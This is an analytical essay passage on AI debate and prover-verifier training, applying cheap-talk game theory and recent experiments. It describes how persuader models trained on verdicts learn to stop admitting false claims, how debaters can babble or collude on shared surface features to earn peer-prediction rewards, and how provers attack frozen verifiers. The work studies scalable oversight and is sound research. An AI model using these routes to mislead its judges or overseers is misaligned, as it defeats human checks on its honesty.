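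Even exact measurement doesn't always exclude silence. In the earlier example with two switches, the debaters argue over whether exactly one is on, and each can reveal one switch. Revealing one switch alone gives no information about the answer, so the first debater gets zero reward whether or not it reveals its switch. If it stays silent, the second debater can't get any reward either, so silence by both is an equilibrium. Rewarding both debaters for the total information in the transcript would give the first a reason to reveal its switch, provided it expects the second to reveal the other.

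### Does collaboration really beat competition?

Chen, Niu and colleagues rank collaborative debate above competitive debate, but they compare the competitive equilibrium in which the judge makes the most errors with the collaborative one in which it makes the fewest. The ranking need not hold if both are evaluated by the same standard. In the earlier example where debater B can show a genuine document exactly when B is right, competition has an equilibrium with no errors. In the example with two switches, collaboration has an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing.

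They also claim that collaborative debate strictly lowers the judge's error rate whenever its messages carry information. This is false for a yes/no verdict, because informative messages can shift the judge's probability of yes without changing the best verdict. In the earlier example, that probability moves from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8, and the best verdict stays the same.

They tested instructions rather than rewards, prompting language models to collaborate, compete or seek consensus, and left training on information gain to future work. They asked the collaborative debaters to supply points the other debater had missed, audit their own claims, state their confidence and support claims with quotations, which the protocol checked for exact matches. Any benefit could therefore come from the checked quotations as well as the shared goal.

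The main task was to detect errors in responses by GPT-4. The researchers scored the judge with F2, which combines recall (the share of errors the judge catches) with precision (the share of its error reports that are correct) and gives recall more weight. Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B as debaters and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the average score was 83.5 for collaboration, 82.1 for consensus-seeking and 62.1 for competition. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0. When GPT-4o-mini was paired with the weaker Mistral Small, collaboration scored 79.4, lower than GPT-4o-mini alone.

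The large gap between collaboration and competition doesn't show that the collaborative judge was better at telling good responses from bad ones. The paper also gives F1 scores, which weigh recall and precision equally, and the two scores together determine both quantities. These are the implied values for a single run with the same two debaters and judge:

| Task | Collaborative: recall | Collaborative: precision | Competitive: recall | Competitive: precision |
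|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing maths problems | 100% | 64% | 64% | 67% |
| Checking facts | 94% | 63% | 62% | 70% |
| Deciding if a question is answerable | 90% | 65% | 37% | 73% |

Competition had higher precision than collaboration on every task, but a lower F2 score because its judge reported far fewer errors. A judge can get a high F2 score by reporting errors everywhere. If 60% of the responses contained an error, a judge that marked every response as wrong without reading any would score 88. Collaborative debate scored 90 on the maths task, and a comparison with such a judge would show how much of that score came from the debate.

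Two other results bear more directly on whether the messages were informative. An independent rater examined the claims made in cases where the two debaters had initially disagreed. Collaborative debates had the largest share of claims that the evidence supported, and competitive debates had the largest share that it contradicted. Changing the judge shifted average F2 by only 0.03 for collaboration but by 22.88 for competition. Both findings suggest that competitive prompts encouraged misleading arguments, though neither shows how the debaters would behave after training on the corresponding rewards.

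### Making lies costly

A developer can also leave the reward for winning in place and charge debaters for false statements. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such a charge to the Crawford–Sobel model. In simplified form, a sender who knows the state *t* and sends a message claiming that the state is *m* receives

$$U_S(a, t) - k\,C(m, t),$$

where *a* is the receiver's action, *C* grows with the size of the lie, and *k* sets how much lying costs. The charge depends only on the message and the truth. The receiver's reaction doesn't affect it.

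That independence is enough to exclude babbling. Suppose that every lie carries a larger penalty than the truth and that the receiver ignores whatever it hears. Lying then lowers the sender's payoff without changing what the receiver does, so the sender tells the truth in every state. But a receiver who hears the truth in every state should stop ignoring it. This holds for any positive *k*.

Rewards that exclude babbling can still allow uninformative play, because a sender may find it worthwhile to make the same claim whether or not it is true. Suppose a persuader earns 1 for a verdict of yes and loses *k* for a false claim. The answer is yes with probability 0.7, and the persuader must claim either "yes" or "no".

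- If *k* is less than 1, a persuader whose true answer is no will pay *k* to say "yes". Everyone says "yes", the judge accepts, and accuracy stays at the blind baseline of 70%.
- If *k* is more than 1, lying costs more than the verdict is worth. Everyone tells the truth, and accuracy is 100%.

A charge of *k* less than 1 still doesn't improve accuracy when the probability of yes falls to 0.3. Persuaders whose claim would be false make it anyway in three cases out of seven, the same mixture that a prover would choose if it could commit first. The judge accepts a claim of "yes" with probability *k*, so lying just breaks even, and accuracy again stays at the blind baseline of 70%. For a bare yes/no verdict, the charge improves accuracy only once it exceeds the value of winning.

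With more possible states and actions, the effect is more gradual. In the equilibria Kartik focuses on, senders in low states reveal their state, while those in the highest states pool on the highest messages. Some pooling remains at any level of *k*, but the equilibria approach full honesty as *k* grows. Almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver corrects for it, so a sender who told the literal truth would seem to be in a lower state than it was.

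Kartik extends the model to senders who can be vague or silent without penalty. If the receiver ignores every message, a sender then does as well by staying silent as by telling the truth, so babbling through silence is again possible unless there are limits on how the receiver may interpret an unexpected claim. A small penalty for silence breaks the tie, because a sender facing an unresponsive judge would then prefer to tell the truth. Such a penalty makes sense only when the sender knows the answer.

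Somebody has to impose these costs on AI debaters. Kartik lists random audits as one source of lying costs, and they suit cases where checking every claim is too expensive. If an auditor checks 2% of claims and imposes a penalty of 100 for each lie it finds, the expected penalty per lie is 2, which is enough to deter the persuader above. The auditor must be able to establish the truth of the claims it checks, and the debater must not be able to predict which claims those will be.

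### Rewarding the speaker who knows

Competition for the judge's approval can sustain honesty even without a penalty for lying. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) study a judge who must choose between two speakers. One is an expert who knows the state, a number between −1 and 1, and the other is a quack who knows nothing about it. Each speaker wants to be chosen, and the judge wants to choose the expert. All messages are cheap talk, but the judge has a noisy signal of the state that is off by at most *e*.

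The judge wins exactly when the expert does, so they share the same interests, and only the quack's are opposed. Babbling is still an equilibrium, because if both speakers' messages are unrelated to the state, the judge can only pick one at random and is right half the time. But in another equilibrium the expert always tells the truth, and no equilibrium gives the judge a better chance of identifying the expert.

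In that equilibrium, the quack picks a number at random from the whole range, so that overall its claims look like the expert's. The judge rules out any speaker whose claim is further than *e* from her signal. If both claims are close enough, each speaker is equally likely to be the expert. The judge then picks the right speaker with probability

$$1 - \frac{e}{2} + \frac{e^2}{6}.$$

With *e* = 0.5, this is 79%. If the judge had no knowledge of her own, she could not distinguish the expert from a quack who imitated the overall pattern of the expert's claims, and she would be right only 50% of the time.

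Whether this equilibrium holds depends on how the judge breaks ties. Suppose she tossed a coin whenever both claims were plausible. With *e* = 0.5, a quack's claim is plausible 50% of the time if he claims 0 but only 25% of the time if he claims 1, so he would make only moderate claims. To prevent this, the judge must favour extreme claims when both are plausible. If she chooses the quack in 42% of ties when he claims 0 and in 83% when he claims 1, he wins about 21% of the time with either claim and has no reason to prefer moderation. This bias doesn't make the judge's choices any worse, because she uses it only when the two speakers are equally likely to be right.

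Hörner and Onuchic apply the model to people who compare answers from two chatbots, one of which has access to the relevant information. If the reward depended directly on how likely each chatbot seemed to be informed, two plausible answers would have to earn the same reward, as with the coin toss. The uninformed chatbot would then favour answers that users already expected. Rewarding only the answer the user chooses lets the user break ties against such answers.

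The judge can't improve on the best equilibrium by committing to a rule in advance or by holding a more elaborate debate, but commitment could still help by ruling out babbling. A committed judge who could also choose neither speaker could identify the expert perfectly, because both speakers know who it is.

The model fits debate only when one debater knows more than the other. The honest equilibrium still exists if the quack has a degraded version of the expert's information. But in the usual design for AI debate, both debaters may be copies of the same system and know equally well which answer is right, in which case the judge would have no difference in knowledge to exploit.

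### Rewards without correct answers

Training a judge on true labels, measuring information gain and auditing claims all require someone to know at least some of the answers. When nobody can check the reports, *peer prediction* methods aim to reward informative ones by comparing each report with somebody else's.

Paying for agreement alone doesn't work. Chen, Niu and colleagues model consensus-seeking debaters as earning more when they are more likely to agree, and two debaters could earn the maximum by giving the same answer to every question. A standard correction is to subtract the rate at which their answers to *different* questions agree:

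$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree on the same question}) - P(\text{agree across different questions}).$$

Suppose the correct answer is yes for half the questions and no for the other half. Two reporters are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. One reporter's answer to one question agrees with the other's answer to a different question half the time. The score is therefore 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18.

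| What both reporters do | Same question | Different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Answer at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Reverse their honest answers | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Say yes if the question has an even number of words | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under peer prediction, honest reporting earns more than always saying yes or answering at random. But if one reporter answers at random, the other earns zero whatever it does, so babbling remains an equilibrium.

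The last row is a more serious problem. If half the questions have an even number of words, and this is unrelated to their answers, the reports are useless to a judge, yet the reporters receive almost three times the reward they would get for honesty. Peer prediction favours the truth only if the reporters have nothing else in common that is easier to agree on. Language models trained on similar text share a great deal, including some mistakes.

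The same calculation applies to a learned judge. A developer who lacks correct answers could have two judges hear separate debates on the same question and score their verdicts against each other. Two judges that ignored the debates would score zero if they always said yes, but they could score highly if they responded to the same surface features of the question.

Recent work has applied peer prediction to language models in two ways. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) bases the reward on *determinant-based mutual information*. For two reporters, this measure uses the determinant of the table of how often each pair of answers occurs. In the example above, honest reporters both give the first answer 34% of the time, both give the second 34% of the time, and differ in each of the two possible ways 16% of the time, so the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16²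 = 0.09. The determinant is zero if either reporter always gives the same answer.

The proof shows that when an agent's peer is honest, distorting an honest report never raises the agent's reward, and lowers it unless the distortion is just a relabelling, such as swapping yes and no. The paper concludes that telling the truth is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. This is true at most in a weak sense, because honesty and babbling both get zero reward against a peer that always says yes. Universal babbling is therefore still an equilibrium. The proof also compares honesty only with distortions of an agent's own answer, so it doesn't cover the case where both agents base their reports on the number of words in the question, which would give a determinant of 0.25.

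*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a third model, which may be weaker than the models under evaluation, to compare their answers. This *expert* predicts what one model (the *target*) will answer, first without and then with another model's answer (the *source*) in view. The source's reward is the increase in log-probability,

$$\log p(\text{target's answer} \mid Q, \text{source's answer}) - \log p(\text{target's answer} \mid Q),$$

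where *Q* is the question. The idea is that honest and informative answers are better predictors of what others will say. The formula is the earlier information-gain reward with the target's answer in place of the truth. An expert that ignored the source's answer would again pay zero for everything, though an expert that can already read and compare answers need not start that way.

A shared habit can still earn a reward here. Suppose every model ends its answer with the same stock phrase, and the expert gives the phrase a probability of 1% before seeing it in the source's answer and 50% afterwards. The source gains 3.9 in log-probability, even though the phrase contains no information about the question. The source would stop earning this reward if the expert learnt to expect the phrase.

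One way to exclude babbling is to make one of the reporters reliably honest, even if it isn't very accurate. Suppose a developer uses a fixed weak reporter that is right 60% of the time and makes no attempt to coordinate. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the weak reporter's, earns 0.06 by reporting honestly and zero by babbling. It also gains nothing by basing its answers on the number of words in the question, as long as the weak reporter's answers are unrelated to that number. However, if the stronger model can predict the weak reporter's mistakes, it can raise its score to 0.50 by giving exactly the same answers as the weak reporter, which lowers its accuracy to 60%.

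## Does it help that words already have meanings?

The proof that babbling is an equilibrium doesn't depend on what the messages mean. It works just as well if the sender's two messages are "swordfish" and "sauerkraut", an example from *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996). But when the debaters and the judge are language models, they have already learnt English before the game begins, so a judge that reads "the answer is yes" can tell what the debater wants it to believe.

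Farrell and Rabin argue that people usually start from a statement's ordinary meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Cheap talk can then fail because the listener doubts the speaker, but not because the listener doesn't understand. They call this the *rich-language assumption*, and under it babbling is a plausible outcome only if the sender has no believable statement that it would benefit from making.

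### Farrell's test

Farrell turned this idea into a formal test in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993). Take any equilibrium and suppose that the sender uses a *neologism*, a message that nobody sends in that equilibrium. Its literal meaning is "the state is in *K*", where *K* is some set of states, and the receiver believes it and responds as well as possible. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, give two conditions for the neologism to be *credible*:

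- In every state in *K*, the sender strictly prefers the receiver's response to what it gets in the equilibrium.
- In every state outside *K*, the sender does at least as well by staying with the equilibrium.

A neologism is credible if the senders who want to use it are exactly those it describes. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no credible neologism exists.

The test needs an unused message, but a babbling sender can randomise over every message and leave none unused. Farrell assumes that an unused message is always available. He finds it implausible that a sender would randomise over many messages with the same meaning. A slight preference for short, simple messages would be enough to prevent it.

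### Shared interests and persuaders

Suppose the answer to a question is yes with probability 0.3. If the sender babbles, the judge always says no. The table shows what the sender earns in that case and what it would earn if the judge believed the new message "the answer is yes".

| Sender's aim | True answer | Payoff from babbling | Payoff if believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct verdict | Yes | 0 | 1 |
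| A correct verdict | No | 1 | 0 |
| A verdict of yes | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A verdict of yes | No | 0 | 1 |

A sender that wants a correct verdict gains from sending the message only when it is true, so the message is credible and babbling fails the test. If the probability of yes were 0.7 instead, the judge would already say yes, and the credible message would be "the answer is no".

The judge has no reason to believe "the answer is yes", because the persuader would gain from being believed whether or not it is true. The persuader has no reason to say "the answer is no" or "I won't say", because neither would change the verdict. No neologism is therefore credible, so the babbling equilibrium is neologism-proof.

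Farrell and Rabin reach the same conclusions about a job applicant. They call babbling absurd when she wants the job that suits her ability, but they accept that cheap talk conveys nothing when she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability.

The result changes again if the persuader has proof. In the earlier example where the judge always sided with debater A, debater B had a genuine document whenever B was right, but kept silent. B would benefit from showing the document and can't show it when B is wrong, so the message is credible and this uninformative equilibrium fails the test. A shared language can't make a persuader's unsupported claims believable, though it can help a judge understand an unexpected proof.

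### Limits of the test

The test doesn't always favour informative equilibria. Lai and Lim studied a game with two sender types, each of which earned 20 by revealing its type and 30 by keeping the receiver uninformed. The message "I won't tell you my type" is then credible, because both types gain if the receiver takes it literally. Full revelation therefore fails the test, while babbling passes.

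Forty students played this game for 20 rounds with only two messages available, one for each type, and another 40 played it with "I won't tell you" as a third. Truthful reports that the receiver acted on correctly made up 66% of outcomes with two messages and 21% with three. In a second game, only one type gained by hiding, so the third message was not credible. There the shares were 55% and 39%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results suggest that people respond to whether a new message is credible, although each version had only four independent groups of players.

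Some games have no equilibrium that passes. In the Crawford–Sobel example with *b* = 1/20, the most informative equilibrium has three intervals, and senders with states above 0.47 get the action 0.73. Suppose one of them announces, "My state is above 0.756." A receiver who believed this would choose 0.878. Senders with states above 0.756 prefer 0.878 to their equilibrium action and those with lower states don't, so the announcement is credible and even the most informative equilibrium fails.

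Chen and colleagues propose a weaker test, *no incentive to separate*, which at least one equilibrium of every Crawford–Sobel game passes. It considers only the sender in the lowest state, the one that other senders would least like the receiver to mistake them for. This sender must do at least as well in the equilibrium as it would if the receiver knew its state:

$$u_S(a_0, 0) \ge u_S\big(a_R(0), 0\big),$$

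where $a_0$ is the action it gets in the equilibrium and $a_R(0)$ is the receiver's best action in state 0. With *b* = 1/20, the lowest sender wants an action of 0.05, and would get 0 by revealing itself, a miss of 0.05. Babbling gives it 0.5, and the equilibrium with two intervals gives it 0.2, so it would rather reveal itself in both cases. With three intervals it gets 0.067, which misses by only 0.017. Only the most informative equilibrium passes.

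One justification for this test is relevant to language models. Suppose there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth, and a small chance that the receiver believes everything. Chen and colleagues show that as both chances shrink to zero, the remaining equilibria pass the test. A small penalty for lying has the same effect. The first result covers only equilibria in which a strategic sender's message never falls as the state rises. Without some such restriction, every equilibrium of the original game can survive in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions.

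The condition doesn't exclude babbling by a persuader either. If the sender always wants a higher action, the lowest type of sender would get its worst possible outcome by revealing itself, so every equilibrium satisfies the condition.

### Does an opposed debater help?

A debater also has an opponent who can contradict it, which might make its claims more believable. Some economic results on cheap talk with several senders look encouraging for debate. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) considers a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed but biased experts, one after the other. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but consulting both is always worthwhile if their biases are opposite. In that case, a chance of rebuttal may even lead them to reveal everything.

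However, the size of the biases matters. An expert who wants the action to be 0.05 too high still prefers a roughly accurate decision to a wildly wrong one, and the decision-maker can use that shared preference. A debater that only wants to win has no such preference. In a working-paper version, Krishna and Morgan (1999) conclude that a cabinet of extremists has no value.

The minimax limit on fixed judges also applies to a learned judge giving a yes/no verdict, because in any equilibrium the judge follows some rule. So if two debaters know the truth and can only make unchecked claims, the verdict can't be more accurate than the blind baseline. Every equilibrium is then uninformative, not just babbling.

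A sincere concession would be believable, but neither debater gains by conceding.

Battaglini showed in 2002 that several advisers can reveal everything when the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose one adviser wants too much spending on roads but agrees with the decision-maker about schools, while another has the opposite bias. The decision-maker can ask the first only about schools and the second only about roads, and neither gains by lying. This requires each adviser to agree with the decision-maker on at least one dimension. A single verdict contested by two debaters can't be divided this way, although a designer could still ask them side questions that don't affect who wins.

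### Language models as senders

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as senders in the Crawford–Sobel game. Each prompt gave the model the state to six decimal places, the bias *b* and the payoff rule, and asked for a single message. The researchers used 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt wording, and logged 39,569 messages in all. A statistical procedure served as the receiver, estimating the state behind each message from other messages that the same model had sent under the same conditions.

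The models were compared with the most informative equilibrium on a scale where babbling scores 0 and full revelation scores 1. The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias *b* | Intervals in the equilibrium | Information in the equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
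| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as they would in equilibrium. As the theory predicts, they revealed less as the conflict of interest grew, but they stayed close to full revelation. Telling them to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

The messages were informative without being literally true. The models typically reported the state plus their bias, so with *b* = 0.12 and a state of 0.40 they would report 0.52. A receiver that has learnt this can subtract 0.12 to recover the state, but someone who took the number literally would be misled. Streb and Torrens, in *Meaningful Talk*, propose a stricter equilibrium concept that requires messages to convey information through their literal meaning, which rules out informative equilibria that use words in some other sense. If a judge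 and the debaters learn a private code, people who later read the transcripts could be misled.

The models' openness doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding the game. When asked separately, the four reasoning models correctly gave both players' ideal actions 91% of the time. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. The reasoning models may have been recalling a standard formula rather than working out the equilibrium. When the hint gave an impossible number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected it in 9% to 35% of its messages, and the other models rarely did, if ever.

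The hint also showed that informative communication can look like babbling when the receiver misreads the messages. With *b* = 0.01, GPT-5.5 used the exact seven-interval partition in 80% of its messages, but the original measurement procedure gave it an information score of only 0.17 because it treated interval numbers, such as the 7 in "Interval 7", as if they were on the same scale as the states. A corrected procedure gave 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53.

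Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory studies finding that people also tend to reveal more in such games than the equilibrium predicts. Language models may have picked up this habit from human text, or from later training to be honest and helpful. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Would the honesty survive further training?

Full revelation was not an equilibrium of the game the models played. If the receiver has learnt to subtract 0.12 from every report, a sender that adds 0.24 instead of 0.12 gets exactly the action it wants, as long as its reports stay in range. The receiver would then have to learn to subtract 0.24, and the sender could exaggerate again.

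But the experiment gave the models no chance to learn this. The researchers fitted the receiver to whatever each model sent, so exaggerating by a constant amount was useless. Against such a receiver, a sender with *b* = 0.12 does better by being open, with an average loss of 0.014 if it reveals everything and 0.050 if it uses the equilibrium's two intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness lowered their loss. They contrast their work with simulations by Condorelli and Furlan, who trained reinforcement-learning agents inside the game and found that communication tended to become less informative as the bias grew.

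If the sender and the judge have the same interests, their shared language leads them to an informative equilibrium. Further training should then preserve the sender's inherited honesty, because the sender earns less when it misleads a judge that believes it.

A persuader's rewards have the opposite effect. Suppose again that the answer is yes with probability 0.3. The persuader always says "yes" when the answer is yes and, at first, always says "no" when the answer is no, out of habit. The judge learns how likely a "yes" is to be true, and accepts it if that probability is at least one half.

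| Share of false cases the persuader admits | Chance that a "yes" is true | Judge's accuracy | Persuader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 80% | 68% | 86% | 44% |
| 57% (four in seven) | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 40% | 42% | 70% | 0% |

While the judge accepts "yes", the persuader loses whenever it admits that a claim is false, so training on the verdict rewards it for admitting this less often. Once it admits fewer than four false cases in seven, the judge does better by rejecting every claim, and accuracy stays at the blind baseline. Stopping at four in seven would be best for the persuader, as it was for the earlier prover that could commit to a policy, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for stopping there.

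This decline is a prediction from the payoffs, and its speed would depend on the training. A developer might slow it by limiting how far the persuader can move from its original behaviour, or by continuing to reward honesty directly. Both measures change the game, which otherwise rewards the persuader only for the verdict. If either measure kept the persuader admitting 80% of false cases, the judge would remain 86% accurate, even though the persuader could win more often by lying.

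## Does gradient training leave uninformative play or fall into it?

The persuader in the last example was honest at first and then stopped being honest. Training often starts instead with messages that carry almost no information and a verifier that hardly reacts to them. Gradient training changes each player's strategy in small steps that would raise that player's own reward if the other player's strategy stayed fixed. These steps sometimes lead away from babbling and sometimes back to it.

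### A model with two messages

Suppose half of all claims are true. The prover knows which and can send message *a* or message *b*. It sends *a* with probability *p*₁ when the claim is true and *p*₀ when it is false. The verifier accepts with probability 1/2 + *r* after *a* and 1/2 − *r* after *b*, so *r* measures how much it reacts. Its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 + r\,(p_1 - p_0).$$

A persuader earns 1 for each acceptance, so its average reward is 1/2 + *r*(*p*₁ + *p*₀ − 1). The table shows how fast each side's reward rises as that side increases one of its own probabilities.

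| | Prover's gradient for *p*₁ | Prover's gradient for *p*₀ | Verifier's gradient for *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want a correct verdict | *r* | −*r* | *p*₁ − *p*₀ |
| The prover is a persuader | *r* | *r* | *p*₁ − *p*₀ |

Gradient training changes neither player when the prover's messages are uninformative (*p*₁ = *p*₀) and the verifier doesn't react to them (*r* = 0), because the verifier learns only from messages that are already informative and the prover learns only from a verifier that already reacts.

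In this example, training starts slightly off that point, with *p*₁ = 0.6, *p*₀ = 0.5 and *r* = 0. Both sides learn at the same rate, and a constant gradient of 1 moves a probability by 1 in one unit of time.

If both want a correct verdict, the verifier begins to favour *a*. The prover then sends *a* more often for true claims and less often for false ones, which gives the verifier a stronger signal. Accuracy is 53% after one unit of time and 92% after two, and reaches 100% shortly afterwards. Babbling is a *saddle point* here, meaning that training moves away from it unless the starting values are exactly right. Training ends at babbling only if *r* starts at exactly −(*p*₁ − *p*₀)/√2. If *r* starts lower, the two sides settle on the reverse code, with *b* for true claims, which works just as well.

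Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that babbling can be stable even when the players share interests, if the listener has a single best action without any messages.

The 70% example shows how this happens. Suppose that 70% of claims are true, that the prover starts by sending *a* and *b* equally often whether or not the claim is true, and that the verifier learns a separate acceptance probability for each message. If the verifier starts by accepting 55% of claims after *a* and 45% after *b*, training leads to perfect accuracy. If it starts at 50.5% and 49.5%, both probabilities climb to 100% before the messages are informative enough to change the best verdict. Because the verifier then accepts every claim, the prover gets no training signal, and accuracy stays at the blind baseline of 70%.

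### A persuader loses what information it had

With balanced labels again and the same start, a persuader produces a very different path.

| Time | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | *r* | Accuracy | Claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 51% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 52% | 60% |
| 2.83 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 52.8% | 75% |
| 3.17 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 50% | 80% |

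The prover sends *a* slightly more often for true claims, so the verifier learns to accept more often when it sees *a*. The prover then sends *a* more often for both true and false claims. The gradients for *p*₁ and *p*₀ are equal, so the gap between them stays at 0.1 until *p*₁ reaches 1, and then *p*₀ catches up. At the end, the prover always sends *a* and the verifier accepts 80% of claims regardless of their truth. Training does not lower this rate, because with balanced labels accepting every claim is as accurate as rejecting every claim.

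In this model, the gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀ never grows, wherever training starts. So a persuader's cheap talk never becomes more informative than it happened to be at initialization.

The verifier's learning speed affects the path of training but not its endpoint. A very fast verifier would raise *r* to its maximum of 1/2 almost at once and have 55% accuracy for a while, but *p*₁ and *p*₀ would still both reach 1. Real networks usually compute probabilities with a function that can approach 1 but not reach it, which slows the last stage but doesn't change the limit.

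### What evidence changes

Now suppose that the prover is still a persuader but can send *a* only when the claim is true, so *p*₀ is fixed at zero and *a* is a proof. The verifier's gradient is then *p*₁, which is positive if the prover ever sends a proof, and the prover's gradient is *r*. From *p*₁ = 0.1 and *r* = 0, both rise until the prover proves every true claim and the verifier is always right.

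The persuader can no longer respond to the verifier's trust by also sending *a* for false claims. It can exploit that trust only by sending more proofs.

This can still fail if the verifier starts out distrustful. Let *p*₁ = 0.1 again but *r* = −0.2, so that the verifier accepts only 30% of claims after a proof and 70% after *b*. The verifier begins to correct its mistake, but the prover is meanwhile learning that proofs don't pay. It stops sending them while *r* is still at −0.17, and the verifier has no further opportunity to learn that they were reliable. If the verifier learns *k* times as fast as the prover, training reaches the informative outcome only when

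$$r > -\sqrt{k}\;p_1$$

at the start. With *k* = 5, the same starting point is just inside this limit. The share of true claims that the prover proves falls from 10% to about 4.5%, and then recovers as the verifier's trust becomes positive.

A network would rarely reduce its proofs to exactly zero, but very rare proofs would have almost the same effect.

### Two theorems about the binary erasure channel

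Anil and colleagues proved a similar result for the binary erasure channel, where a persuader that is rewarded when the judge answers 1 can send either the true bit or a blank. The formal version has several different blanks.

According to their Theorem 4, gradient descent leads to honest proof as long as every permitted message starts with a positive probability. The prover ends up sending "1" whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier answers 1 only after receiving that message. The theorem is stated for "reasonable learning rates", but its proof assumes more specifically that the prover learns much more slowly than the verifier.

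1. The verifier settles first on its best reply to the current prover. It is almost certain of 1 after "1", almost certain of 0 after "0", and somewhere in between after a blank. A small penalty on overconfidence keeps it from reaching complete certainty.
2. The prover takes these reactions as given. When the bit is 1, "1" works better than a blank, so it sends "1" more often. When the bit is 0, a blank works better than "0", so it sends "0" less often.
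3. Blanks now come more often from zeros, and the verifier's probability of 1 after a blank falls. This makes "1" even more attractive by comparison, and the process continues until the prover sends a proof for every 1.

Once that happens, a blank and a "0" both mean zero, and the prover has no reason to stop reporting any zeros it still reports.

In Theorem 5, the prover leads, so its gradient includes the verifier's reaction to any change in the prover's policy. Anil and colleagues prove that this prover ends up sending only blanks, regardless of the bit or the learning rates.

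Comparing the two gradients shows why the outcomes are opposite. Let *s* be the probability that the prover sends "1" when the bit is 1, suppose it always sends a blank when the bit is 0, and ignore the penalty on overconfidence. With *u* = 1/(1 − *s*), the effect of raising *s* on the prover's average loss is

$$-\tfrac12\ln(1+u) \quad\text{if the verifier's reactions stay fixed,}$$

$$\tfrac12\big[u-\ln(1+u)\big] \quad\text{if the verifier adjusts.}$$

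A small increase in *s* always lowers the prover's loss if the verifier's reactions stay fixed, but always raises it once the verifier adjusts. For example, at *s* = 0.5, raising *s* by 0.01 lowers the prover's loss by about 0.0055 at the verifier's current reactions. But a blank then becomes stronger evidence of a zero, and after the verifier adjusts, the prover's loss is about 0.0045 higher than before the increase. An ordinary gradient step doesn't account for that adjustment, so the prover keeps disclosing even though it ends up worse off.

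A developer could accidentally bring the adjustment back by training many provers, each with its own verifier, and keeping the prover with the lowest loss at the end. That selection would favour provers whose silence had kept their verifiers uncertain, even if each prover had used ordinary gradients throughout.

### What the trained networks learnt

The simulations of the binary erasure channel used small neural networks and 16 tokens. The verifier first learnt that the token "0" meant zero, and after around 400 iterations it had learnt to answer 1 only when it received "1". The theorem's result therefore also held when networks replaced the separately adjustable probabilities. But the test was easy, because an untrained prover choosing among 16 tokens will send the proof fairly often by chance.

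In the harder image task, every image contains either a blue or a red plus sign. The trained prover pointed to the plus when it was blue and to the most convincing patch when it was red, and the verifier learnt to reject those patches.

To check that the verifiers weren't relying on a tell in the provers' messages, Anil and colleagues froze the verifiers, then attacked them by training the provers further and by searching directly for persuasive messages. For comparison, they also attacked verifiers that had trained with a cooperative prover, one trained to elicit the right answer in every case.

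| Task | Prover during training | True claims accepted | False claims rejected: further prover training | False claims rejected: direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary erasure channel | Persuader | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary erasure channel | Cooperative | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Blue or red plus | Persuader | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Blue or red plus | Cooperative | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The paper labels the figures for false claims as precision in some places and specificity in others. Only specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, is consistent with the zeros, because a verifier that accepted every claim in a balanced set would have a precision of 50%.

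The cooperative rows match the two-message model. When the prover and verifier share interests, training leads them out of babbling, but it doesn't penalize a code that a liar could also use. Once the prover becomes a persuader, it sends whichever message the verifier has learned to read as "yes", regardless of the true answer. A verifier trained against a persuader has already encountered this attack during training.

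These results show that training can find a sound protocol, but not how often it does. For the image task, the paper reports the best of four random seeds, at the checkpoint where the frozen verifier did best against optimised messages. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, so a verifier taken from an arbitrary point might have been easier to fool. The attacks could also miss a convincing false proof that is hard to find, as the researchers acknowledge.

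### Making the verifier lead

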